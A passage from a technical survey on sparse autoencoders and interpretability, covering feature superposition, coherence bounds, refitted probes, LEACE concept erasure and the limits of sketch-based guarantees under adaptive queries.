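where z lists the strengths of the N features and has at most k non-zero entries.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120° apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Strengths are never negative, and at most two features are active at once. If the first two have strengths 0.2 and 1, the activation is (−0.3, 0.87). Taking the dot product with v₁ to read the first feature gives −0.3 instead of 0.2, because the second feature contributes −0.5. No other linear readout avoids this problem, because the three directions add up to zero, so any readout that gives 1 on v₁ gives values on v₂ and v₃ that add up to −1.

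A nonlinear method can still recover both strengths exactly. Only the first two features can produce this activation with non-negative strengths, and solving two equations gives 0.2 and 1. The method must first work out which features are active, which is a nonlinear step, and then measure their strengths.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes linear from nonlinear superposition, using definitions from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). A feature is in linear superposition if some linear readout explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of its variance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can do so. Like Lee and colleagues' test for linear representation, this definition averages over inputs, so a feature can meet it even if the readout fails on rare inputs.

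### Coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence μ of a set of directions is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. The readout vᵢ gives feature i's strength zᵢ plus interference, the sum of zⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over the other active features. If at most k features are active and no strength exceeds 1, the interference is at most (k − 1)μ for an active feature and kμ for an inactive one.

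The Welch bound limits how small the coherence can be:

μ ≥ √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))).

This follows from the N × N table of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to N, but at most n of them are non-zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the table's squared entries, is therefore at least N²/n. The diagonal accounts for N of this sum, so the other N(N − 1) squared entries average at least (N − n)/(n(N − 1)), and the largest of them must be at least that big.

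*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same limit applies when the readouts differ from the feature directions, as long as each readout gives 1 on its own feature.

With a width of n = 4,096 and N = 65,536 features, the coherence is at least 0.015. If a set of directions reached this limit and k = 50 features were active at once, the interference on an active feature could be as large as 49 × 0.015, or about 0.74. An active feature with strength 1 could have a readout as low as 0.26, while an inactive feature could have one as high as 0.76, so no threshold would always separate them. With these directions as readouts, a threshold is guaranteed to separate active from inactive features only when at most 33 are active.

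Random directions have a higher coherence, nearly 0.1 at this size. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, use finite-field algebra to construct directions whose coherence is within a constant factor of 1/√n, even when N is a fixed power of n. The coherence of random directions is larger by a further factor of about √(ln n).

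### The cost of linear readouts

A coherence below ε/k keeps interference below ε for every set of k features. Garg and colleagues show that random directions achieve this once the width is of order k² ln N / ε². In the example, this width is about 27,700, leaving out ε and the constants.

No choice of directions and linear readouts can do much better. The proof uses the table of every readout's response to every feature, which has rank at most n. If n is too small, a theorem by Alon implies that any group of about N/(4k + 1) features, 326 in the example, contains a pair in which one feature's readout responds to the other feature by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some readout to respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating k such features together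 produces an error above ε.

The lower bound on the width is of order (k²/ln k) × ln(N/k). It also holds if features are only on or off and each readout only has to classify them with a fixed threshold. Adding an offset and an increasing activation function doesn't lower the bound. In the example, the formula gives about 4,600, ignoring constant factors, which is too close to the width of 4,096 to show whether that width is enough.

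### Typical interference

Interference is usually much smaller than the worst case. If 49 terms of size 0.015 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically √49 × 0.015, or about 0.11.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a theorem. Fix the set of active features, then draw all the feature directions at random. With no other noise, every one of the N readouts is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

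n ≥ 2k ln(2N/δ)/ε².

This grows in proportion to k rather than k². The guarantee is of the "for each" type because the active set is chosen before the directions are drawn. Once the directions are fixed, some sets of k features will still fail.

A normal approximation gives the failure rate in the example. Suppose the directions are random, a random set of 50 features is active with strength 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The interference on an inactive feature then has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a given inactive feature crosses the threshold in about one activation in 330,000. With over 65,000 inactive features, at least one crosses it in about 18% of activations. Vompa tested this kind of approximation on smaller dictionaries, with 40,000 trials per setting, and found it close when failures were rare.

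The features active in real text are not a random set. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and can have similar directions, so their interference helps a readout. A rarer combination such as "Christmas in July" lacks this benefit. An adversary could also search for combinations that cause large errors. With random directions, activating the 50 features that align best with a given readout would make it read about 2.7 even though its own feature was absent.

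### Restricted isometry and nonlinear recovery

Nonlinear methods can cover every set of k features at a lower cost. They need A to keep sparse vectors apart. A has the restricted isometry property of order s, with constant ρ, if

(1 − ρ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + ρ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries. Two vectors with k non-zero entries each differ in at most 2k places. If the property holds at order 2k with ρ below 1, A therefore can't map two different k-sparse vectors to the same activation.

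For a random A, the property follows from the earlier results on subspaces. The vectors that are non-zero only on a given set of s features form an s-dimensional subspace, and A acts on it as a sketch of length n. The net argument or the singular-value bound covers every vector in that subspace. There are at most (eN/s)^s such sets, so a union bound over them adds a term of order s ln(N/s) to the required width. With s = 2k, the required width is of order k ln(N/k)/ρ², or about 360 in the example, ignoring constants.

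Basis pursuit then recovers z by choosing the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, out of all vectors z′ with Az′ = x. This is a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. Vompa cites a 2008 theorem by Candès showing that if ρ is below √2 − 1 at order 2k, recovery is exact, or stable if the activation contains noise.

Constants change the comparison considerably. The table uses an allowed error of 0.5 for linear readouts and a failure probability of 1% throughout. The last figure comes from combining Candès's condition with the Davidson–Szarek bound.

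| Guarantee for N = 65,536 and k = 50 | Order | Width without constants | Width with constants from a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readouts, every set of k features | k² ln N | 27,700 | 536,000 |
| Linear readouts, one set fixed in advance | k ln N | 550 | 6,600 |
| Nonlinear recovery, every set of k features | k ln(N/k) | 360 | 50,000 |

None of these proofs covers a width of 4,096. The first requires more dimensions than there are features, so each feature could have its own coordinate. At 4,096, the Davidson–Szarek bound still shows that a random A almost certainly preserves at least 24% of the length of the difference between any two 50-sparse vectors. Every such vector is therefore identifiable in principle, but the bound doesn't show that basis pursuit would find it.

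In practice, recovery needs far less width than the proofs require. In simulations with 50 to 200 features in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery with the true dictionary became nearly perfect at a width of around 2k ln(N/k). That would be about 720 in the example.

Recovering z exactly would preserve every linear readout, including those for concepts outside the dictionary, because z determines x and therefore w·x for any w. Logging 50 strengths and 50 positions per activation would be enough to recover z. A developer who didn't know the dictionary could instead store a random sketch of several hundred numbers, and an auditor who did know it could later recover z from the sketch.

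However, these guarantees assume that activations are exactly sparse. If there is a remainder, stable recovery only bounds the error by a constant times the remainder's length. This is no better than the bound that reconstruction error already gives.

### Whether a trained SAE inherits the guarantee

The compressed-sensing guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a trained SAE, because it depends on both the dictionary and the decoding method. Most random matrices have the restricted isometry property, but a trained dictionary isn't random and may not have it. Checking the property directly in the example would require examining more than 10³²³ sets of 100 features. Coherence is easy to compute, but guarantees based on it again require a width of order k².

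The usual encoder also doesn't perform the recovery that the theorem describes. It computes scores with linear readouts and applies a fixed threshold, so Garg and colleagues' lower bound applies to it. An encoder that keeps the k highest scores has a threshold that varies with the input, which their lower bound doesn't cover, but its scores contain the same interference.

Borobia and colleagues measured how readable real dictionaries are, using 24 published SAE decoders and 16 published matrices of output weights from a language model's internal layers. Some of the SAEs had the same shape as the example, 4,096 by 65,536. For each feature they computed the ordinary leverage score hᵢ, with feature directions in place of tokens. For the best linear readout that gives 1 on feature i, the squared responses to all the other features add up to 1/hᵢ − 1. The scores always add up to n, so the average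 interference is lowest when they are all equal.

The real dictionaries came close to the theoretical limit on this average measure, with mean squared interference 0.6% to 20% above it. Dictionaries of random directions with the same shape were at most 0.05% above it. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model were within 0.7% of the limit, so most of the excess seems to come from what the trained model had learned.

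The worst case was much less favourable. Each of the 40 matrices had at least one feature that no linear readout and threshold could classify correctly in all combinations once the number of active features reached some value between 13 and 45. The example has 50 active features, so none of these matrices could support a uniform guarantee for linear readouts there. The result concerns the least readable feature and the hardest combinations, so it doesn't imply that typical readings are wrong.

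The average and the worst case can differ greatly. In an extreme example, a dictionary consists of several copies of the same n perpendicular directions. Its average interference is exactly at the limit, but each feature shares its direction with at least one other, so no method can tell which of them is active.

Training on squared error may make the worst case worse. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 sparse features. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed the function perfectly for half of the features and not at all for the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed the function about equally well for all 100.

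Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect in networks with 400 neurons and 800 features. In networks trained on squared error, the least readable feature could be classified reliably only when at most one feature was active. Training on the fourth power of the error raised this limit to 10 active features, compared with 8 for untrained random directions. These are toy tasks, but SAEs are also usually trained on squared error.

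### Unseen combinations of features

A readout can also fail because training never included some combination of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations, for which they knew the true dictionary. In the main runs, 10 features were active at a time, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether the strength of feature 1 was above 0.5. During training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list. In the test, where guessing would be right half the time, it always appeared with features from the second half.

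The comparison covered linear probes, several kinds of SAE, and sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation instead of using a trained encoder. Sparse coding with the true dictionary got about 97% of the unseen combinations right at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained the information that the other methods missed.

Sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the data reached 92% at sizes up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but fell behind the probe at larger sizes. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. In a separate series with 100 features, SAEs did worse than the probe with any amount of training data up to 100,000 activations.

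To find out whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary caused the errors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with sparse coding. This barely improved the correlation between true and recovered strengths, which stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, whereas sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the k highest scores, were an exception at 100 features, where their dictionary vectors had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions. At 5,000 features, no method learned the right directions. A top-k SAE activated about the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct.

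The failure at large sizes may partly reflect a lack of data. Those runs used 5,000 training activations, so with 10,000 features, each feature was active in only about five. SAEs for language models train on far more data per feature. The results for 100 features are better evidence against SAE encoders, because the extra data didn't help there.

Tests on language models show much smaller differences. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with SAE codes. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the three averages were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

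Vompa tested encoders that refine their codes over several steps. One of them, matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the best-fitting feature and subtracts its contribution. With 32 active features on Qwen3-4B, it added 0.041 to the model's next-token prediction loss, compared with 0.100 for a one-step encoder, though explained variance rose only from 99.89% to 99.90%. A different iterative encoder did worse than the one-step version when it ran for 8 or 16 steps, so extra computation doesn't reliably help.

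These language-model tests used the same kind of text for training and testing. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text, so the failure they found in synthetic data has not been tested in real models.

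## Readouts refitted after compression

In these language-model tests, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of activation or code, so their results apply to refitted readouts. An auditor with labelled examples can also refit a readout after compression. With refitting, one matrix describes the effect of compression on every possible labelling.

### The prediction operator

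Let a target y be a list of T numbers, one per token, such as 1 for deceptive text and −1 for everything else. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

‖Xw − y‖²/T + λ‖w‖².

The solution is w = (XᵀX + TλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, and its predictions Xw equal Ky, where

K = X(XᵀX + TλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The T × T matrix K, called the prediction operator, doesn't depend on y, so the same matrix gives the best regularised predictions for every target. Its diagonal entries are the tokens' ridge leverage scores, which add up to the effective dimension d_eff(λ). If y lists the activations' values along a principal direction with variance σ², the predictions are y multiplied by σ²/(σ² + λ), which is that direction's term in d_eff(λ). The penalty λ therefore acts as a variance floor, because directions with variance far below λ add little to d_eff(λ).

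Refitting on the reconstructions X̂ gives a second operator, K̂, and the predictions for y change by Δy, where Δ = K − K̂. Deshpande calls the squared length of Δy the distortion of the target. The eigenvalue argument for frozen readouts carries over, with targets in place of readouts and ΔᵀΔ in place of M:

- The largest singular value of Δ, written ‖Δ‖, is the largest change for any target of length 1.
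- The squared Frobenius norm, ‖Δ‖_F², is the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing it by T gives the mean squared change for a random target of length 1.

When every label is 1 or −1, the root-mean-square change in the prediction across tokens is also at most ‖Δ‖. The norm ‖Δ‖ never exceeds 1, because the eigenvalues of K and K̂ lie between 0 and 1.

The table gives both norms for the 1,024-direction SVD from the earlier example, where the i-th variance is 1/i. No refit can recover a dropped direction, so the singular values of Δ are the factors σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) for i above 1,024.

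| Penalty λ | Largest change for a target of length 1, ‖Δ‖ | Frobenius norm, ‖Δ‖_F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 17 |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 44 |

A heavily regularised probe hardly uses the faint directions, so it loses little when compression removes them. With a penalty of only λ = 0.0001, the probe does rely on them, and its predictions for the worst target change by 91% of the target's length. A guarantee for refitted readouts therefore has to state the penalty used.

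### The worst target and the average target

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses refitted readouts to compare two networks. It defines the distance between two sets of activations as the largest root-mean-square difference between the refitted predictions, over all targets whose mean square is at most 1. For a finite set of tokens, this maximum is ‖Δ‖. But the formula the paper derives from this definition and uses in every experiment gives ‖Δ‖_F, which is usually larger.

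The gap is in the proof of their Lemma 1. Let gᵢ be row i of Δ, so that the prediction for token i changes by gᵢ·y. The definition uses a single target y, chosen to maximise the average of (gᵢ·y)² over all tokens. The proof instead moves the supremum inside the average and maximises each term separately, which gives the squared length of gᵢ. A target of length 1 reaches that maximum only if it points along gᵢ, and different tokens generally need different targets. The proof therefore gives an upper bound on the quantity in the definition, with equality only if Δ has rank 1.

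For example, suppose Δ = diag(0.3, 0.4). For a target (a, b) of length 1, the squared change is 0.09a² + 0.16b². This is largest at b = 1, so the supremum is 0.4. The formula adds the two separate maxima, 0.09 and 0.16, and takes the square root, which gives 0.5.

The computed distance is still a valid uniform guarantee, since no target can change by more, but it can be very loose. At λ = 0.01 in the table, it is 29 times the true worst case.

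Harvey and colleagues derive the same formula as an average. If the entries of a target are random and uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared change in its predictions is exactly ‖Δ‖_F². This is consistent with ‖Δ‖_F² being an upper bound for targets of length 1, because the random targets have a typical length of √T.

GULP's main test on prediction tasks supports reading its distance as an average over targets. Boix-Adserà and colleagues took 37 image classifiers, gave each of 5,000 images a random label, and fitted a ridge regression to predict the labels from each network's activations. They measured how much the predictions differed between networks on 3,000 other images. At each ridge penalty, the distance computed with that penalty ranked pairs of networks by this difference better than any rival measure. Random labels represent average targets, so the test doesn't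 show how well the distance tracks differences on the worst target. In preliminary experiments, the distance also failed to predict differences between logistic regressions, which are more commonly used as probes.

Anyone who can compute the average can also compute the true worst case. Δ has T rows, but its rank is at most 2n, and its non-zero eigenvalues are those of a 2n × 2n matrix built from XᵀX, X̂ᵀX̂ and XᵀX̂. For a width n of 4,096, the smaller matrix has 8,192 rows, regardless of how many tokens the log covers.

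Both norms apply only to the tokens they were computed on. For activations of length at most 1, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the squared distance computed from T inputs differs from its value for the whole distribution by at most a constant times √(ln(2n/δ)/T)/λ³. At λ = 0.01, 1/λ³ is a million, so at a width of 4,096 the bound, ignoring the constant, drops below 1 only after about 14 trillion inputs. In their experiments, however, 10,000 images were enough for a stable estimate.

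### Equal reconstruction error, different readouts

Reconstruction error also limits the damage to refitted readouts, but far more weakly than for frozen ones. Deshpande proves that

‖Δ‖_F ≤ (‖X‖ + ‖X̂‖) × ‖X − X̂‖_F / (Tλ),

where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of X. In the 1/i example with λ = 0.01, an approximation that explains 99% of the variance gets a bound of about 60, although ‖Δ‖ can't exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 1, the approximation would have to explain 99.9997% of the variance.

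His equal-error proposition shows that two reconstructions can match on every usual score and still preserve different readouts. For example, suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty is λ = 0.5. One reconstruction changes only the first activation, to (1.5, 0), and the other changes only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25, one active feature per token, and the same ‖Δ‖_F, about 0.19.

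Suppose the target is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. Ridge regression predicts 0.5 for the first token from the original activations, 0.69 from the first reconstruction and 0.5 from the second. For the opposite target, the first reconstruction preserves the predictions exactly and the second changes them. Any average score is therefore the same for both reconstructions.

A change can count as distortion even when it makes a probe more accurate. In the example, the true label is 1, and stretching the activation made the penalty less restrictive, which moved the prediction from 0.5 to 0.69. Low distortion means that refitted probes behave as they did before, which an auditor needs in order to transfer conclusions between the original and refitted probes, but high distortion does not necessarily mean that information was lost.

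### Training an SAE to preserve readouts

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE adds distortion to the training objective. It minimises

α × ‖X − X̂‖_F²/‖X‖_F² + γ × ‖ΔY‖_F²/‖KY‖_F² + a sparsity term,

where the columns of Y are random targets and α and γ are fixed weights. The second fraction is the distortion relative to the size of the original predictions. The first term has to stay, because distortion is zero whenever X̂ is a rotated copy of X, and the network's later layers couldn't use rotated activations.

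In the GPT-2 runs, the training code computes the operators on groups of 128 tokens, so K has only 128 rows. The penalty λ is set to give an effective dimension of about 32, a quarter of the group size. The extra term made each SAE training step about 21% slower, not counting the time spent running the language model.

The new term would not change a low-rank approximation. Deshpande proves that the truncated SVD minimises ‖Δ‖_F among all approximations of a given rank, just as it minimises reconstruction error. But the term does change how much weight each direction gets relative to the others. In the 1/i example at λ = 0.01, dropping the first direction adds 100 times as much squared error as dropping the hundredth, but only about four times as much distortion. An SAE can use different dictionary vectors for different tokens, so the new weights can change what it keeps.

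The main experiment used activations of width 768 from the eighth block of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 dictionary vectors, with about 32 active per token. In a preliminary sweep, Deshpande chose the smallest γ that cut distortion by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. He then trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. The SAEs in each pair had the same random initialization and data order, and differed only in the objective.

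On new text, the decoder-preserving SAEs had 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% less distortion than their partners, and their reconstruction error was also 0.06% to 0.31% lower. A larger γ cut distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

A developer can also train for particular targets by drawing Y mostly from a chosen family. Deshpande tried this on synthetic activations, with the family confined to a subspace of faint features. The median distortion of new targets from that subspace was 25.3% lower than with an ordinary SAE, and it was lower with all ten random seeds. The median reconstruction error did not increase. The weighted distortion also gives a uniform bound for every target in a declared family, but only on the tokens used to compute it.

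### An uneven gain

An 11% average improvement could hide targets that got worse. To find them, Deshpande computes the advantage operator

Q = Δ₁ᵀΔ₁ − Δ₂ᵀΔ₂,

where Δ₁ belongs to the ordinary SAE and Δ₂ to the decoder-preserving one. For any target y, yᵀQy is the reduction in distortion. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, then no target got worse.

Q was not positive semidefinite for any of the 128 groups of test tokens in any of the three runs. Every group had a positive average but some clearly negative eigenvalues. The decoder-preserving SAE did better by a clear margin on 67% to 69% of random targets, the ordinary one did on 9% to 10%, and the rest were too close to call. It was also hard to predict which targets the decoder-preserving SAE would do better on. It was clearly better in all three runs on 32.7% of targets, hardly more than the 31.8%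 expected if the runs were independent.

Most labels of interest to an auditor also differ from random targets. A concept such as deception gives similar labels to similar text, whereas a random target assigns unrelated numbers to 128 tokens. Deshpande tested concepts on one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, another small language model, using 113 labelled tasks in 60 families. Probes limited to five dictionary features had an AUROC 0.004 lower with the decoder-preserving SAE, a small but statistically significant loss for this pair. Probes on the full code or the full reconstruction showed almost no difference. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation when SAEs are used to match concepts between models. Training for one kind of match did not reliably produce the others.

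The gain also did not carry over to every frozen computation. Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 without refitting anything. On ordinary text, the output distribution moved slightly closer to the original model's. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs on indirect-object identification (IOI), which asks the model to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul left the party, Paul handed the keys to" with the right name. The original GPT-2 gets 99.7% of the prompts right.

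### Probing with sparse codes

An auditor may prefer to fit a probe to the sparse code. The reconstruction is a linear function of the code, so a probe with access to the whole code can compute every readout of x̂. But with tens of thousands of entries and perhaps a thousand labelled examples, it can overfit badly. Researchers therefore usually limit the probe to a small selection of entries, hoping that a few good features generalise better than thousands of raw coordinates.

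Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

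They simulated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. The practitioner picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but this often did not improve the test score. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage with few examples or very imbalanced classes. They also did no better than logistic regression on raw activations when some training labels were wrong.

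SAE probes also generalized worse than probes on raw activations when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. The feature responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one. The AUROC of a probe on raw activations fell less, so the activations contained a signal for the concept that this feature missed.

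Some apparent successes depended on weak baselines. When the SAE probe took the maximum of each feature over the tokens in a prompt, it beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. A baseline that could also combine information from several tokens reduced that share to 8.7%. The clearest success was in finding mislabelled data. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single SAE feature classified the mislabelled examples much better than logistic regression did, although their overall accuracy was about the same.

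Later results have been mixed. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on text, described above, SAE codes scored about one percentage point lower than raw activations. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that the type of SAE made little difference to classification on unfamiliar images, and that the SAE for a ResNet did worse than its baseline. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced the fixed threshold in an SAE's encoder with a trainable function, which improved reconstruction at the same sparsity in three language models. The change did not reduce the accuracy of sparse probes, but the tests did not show that it made them more accurate.

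All of these comparisons average over tasks or examples, so a one-point difference could mean that every concept was preserved almost perfectly or that a few were lost completely. Kantamneni and colleagues' French example is more relevant to a safety argument because it identifies one readout that failed almost entirely on one kind of input.

### Erasing a concept from every linear readout

An exact guarantee over all refitted linear readouts exists for one narrow purpose, which is removing a concept rather than preserving it. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for editing activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. Its suggested uses include keeping a classifier from relying on gender or race, and removing a concept from a network to see how the network's behaviour changes.

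The edit succeeds exactly when every coordinate of the edited activation has zero covariance with the concept's labels. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means that the two classes have the same average activation. In terms of the prediction operator, the condition is K̂y = 0, where y lists the labels after subtracting their mean. This is equivalent to X̂ᵀy = 0 for any penalty λ.

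The guarantee extends beyond ridge regression to any linear predictor w·x̂ + b with a loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or the logistic loss.

1. The two classes have the same mean activation, so the predictor has the same average output c on both.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each class is at least the loss from predicting c every time.
3. The constant prediction c is therefore at least as good as the predictor.

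If the edited activations have the same mean in every class, no linear predictor can beat the best constant, even a predictor designed after seeing them. If the class means differ at all, some linear predictor has a lower squared error than any constant.

LEACE meets this condition with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations, among all edits that apply one fixed linear map and add a constant. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) sets out, the edited activation is

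x̂ = x − Σ^½ P (Σ^½)⁺ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean, Σ the covariance matrix, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the mean and rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1. The matrix P then picks out the direction along which the class means differ, and the rest of the formula converts that component back to the original units and subtracts it.

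P covers at most c − 1 dimensions for a concept with c classes, and only one for a concept with two. Hiding a two-class concept from every linear predictor therefore takes only one dimension, while preserving every linear readout of a general set of activations takes all n.

The same condition can also test approximations that were not designed to erase anything. An auditor with labelled examples can reconstruct them and compare the class means of the reconstructions x̂, which takes one subtraction per coordinate. If the means coincide, standard ways of fitting a linear probe to x̂ will not detect the class difference, so a negative result from such a probe is not evidence about the original network.

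### Limits of linear erasure

The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it doesn't rule out a readout that detects the concept with high accuracy or AUROC, neither of which is a convex loss. Suppose a readout gives 0 on every example without the concept, 1 on 90% of examples with it, and −9 on the other 10%. Both classes then have a mean of 0, so the condition holds along this readout and ordinary regression learns a constant. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced dataset correctly, and the AUROC is 0.9.

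Nonlinear readers can do even better. Suppose activations with the concept are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and activations without it are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), also equally often. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, yet the product of the two coordinates always identifies the class. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the general point that the information a reader can use depends on which predictors it is allowed to fit, so two sets of activations can look different to a linear reader and identical to a more flexible one.

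The later layers of a neural network process an earlier layer's activations nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied LEACE at layer 9 of a trainable copy of DINOv2, an image model, to hide the background of each picture. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The two background classes had the same mean but different covariances. Later layers turned the difference in covariance into a difference in means, so linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

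A concept can also leak through other information that the edit keeps. Suppose gender shifts a readout up among nurses and down by the same amount among surgeons. The shifts can cancel overall, so the condition holds, but someone who knows each person's profession can fit a separate probe to each group. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) measures this kind of leakage by fitting separate probes within each class of the main task. If the concept is correlated with the task, any edit that keeps the task predictable may have to leave the concept partly predictable too.

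The covariance is exactly zero only on the data used to compute the edit. For two equally common classes, T independent tokens and a width of n, a rough calculation suggests that sampling error leaves the class means about 2√(n/T) standard deviations apart along the worst direction. At a width of 4,096, the gap is 0.4 standard deviations with 100,000 tokens and 0.04 with 10 million. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61 if the scores are normally distributed, although finding the worst direction would take a large new set of labelled examples. A change in the type of text could make the gap much larger.

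Several later methods relax one of LEACE's restrictions. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* includes in its comparison, keeps the linear guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the activations and the labels of a task the user wants to keep. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives the smallest possible edit when the edited activation can be any function of the original. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* lets the edit depend on the true label as well, which permits a smaller change. *Oracle LEACE* warns that this edit can increase the information available to nonlinear readers, because the change to each activation depends on its label.

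Other methods try to block nonlinear readouts directly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the activations onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the full distributions of the classes match, not just their means. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the number of remaining dimensions fell, so protection requires removing far more than one dimension. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies. Three kinds of nonlinear probe were then only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting gender than always guessing the more common one, and could still identify the person's profession about 74% of the time. These results apply to the particular probes tested, and the paper notes that one family of probes can miss what another detects.

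## Readouts chosen after the approximation is known

LEACE's guarantee covers even a predictor that someone designs after seeing the edited activations. The guarantees for random sketches are weaker because they assume that the readouts and activations, or the subspace containing them, do not depend on the draw of Π. An auditor who picks a readout after studying a sketch can violate this assumption without noticing.

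### For each vector or for all vectors

If a sketch Π has m rows and m is less than the width n, the vectors that Π maps to zero form a null space of at least n − m dimensions. For a width of 4,096 and m = 1,840, that is at least 2,256 dimensions. If a readout w lies in the null space, Πw·Πx is zero for every activation x, whatever the value of w·x.

This is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any one vector fixed in advance, the chance that this sketch changes its squared length by more than 30% is at most about one in two trillion. But no draw of Π works for all vectors, because every draw has a null space. Anyone who knows Π can find a nonzero vector in that null space by solving m linear equations.

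The guarantees discussed so far differ in what they leave open until after the draw.

| Approximation | What must not depend on the draw | What an auditor may choose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sketched coordinates, finite list | The list of readouts and the activations | Any readout on the list |
| Sketched coordinates, subspace | The subspace and the activations | Any readout in the subspace |
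| Sketched or sampled tokens | The activations | Any readout |
| Truncated SVD or Frequent Directions | Nothing, since there is no random draw | Any readout |

Even a token sketch can have a much weaker guarantee when an auditor refits a readout to labels chosen after the sketch is drawn. Suppose the sketch combines a billion tokens into 410,000 rows, and the auditor uses it for a least-squares fit. If the labels were fixed before the draw, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* gives a bound that typically limits the squared error to about 1.5 times the best possible. Labels chosen afterward are covered by the survey's bound for all labels at once, but for this sketch that bound allows about 3,100 times the best possible error.

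Sparse recovery has a similar gap. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) compares the best guarantees available from a short sketch. If a vector has one coordinate of 64 and 4,095 coordinates of ±1, and the aim is to recover its largest coordinate with ε = 0.1, the "for each" guarantee limits the length of the error to about 70 and the "for all" guarantee limits it to about 410. A reconstruction of all zeros has an error of about 91, so it would satisfy the "for all" guarantee.

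### Adaptive queries

Keeping Π secret is not enough if people can see answers computed from it. Hardt and Woodruff study a game in which one player holds a hidden matrix Π and the other submits vectors x. The queries are adaptive, so the second player can use earlier answers to choose later vectors. The first player sees only Πx and has to say whether x is short (length at most 1) or long (length at least B). Either answer is acceptable if the length is between 1 and B.

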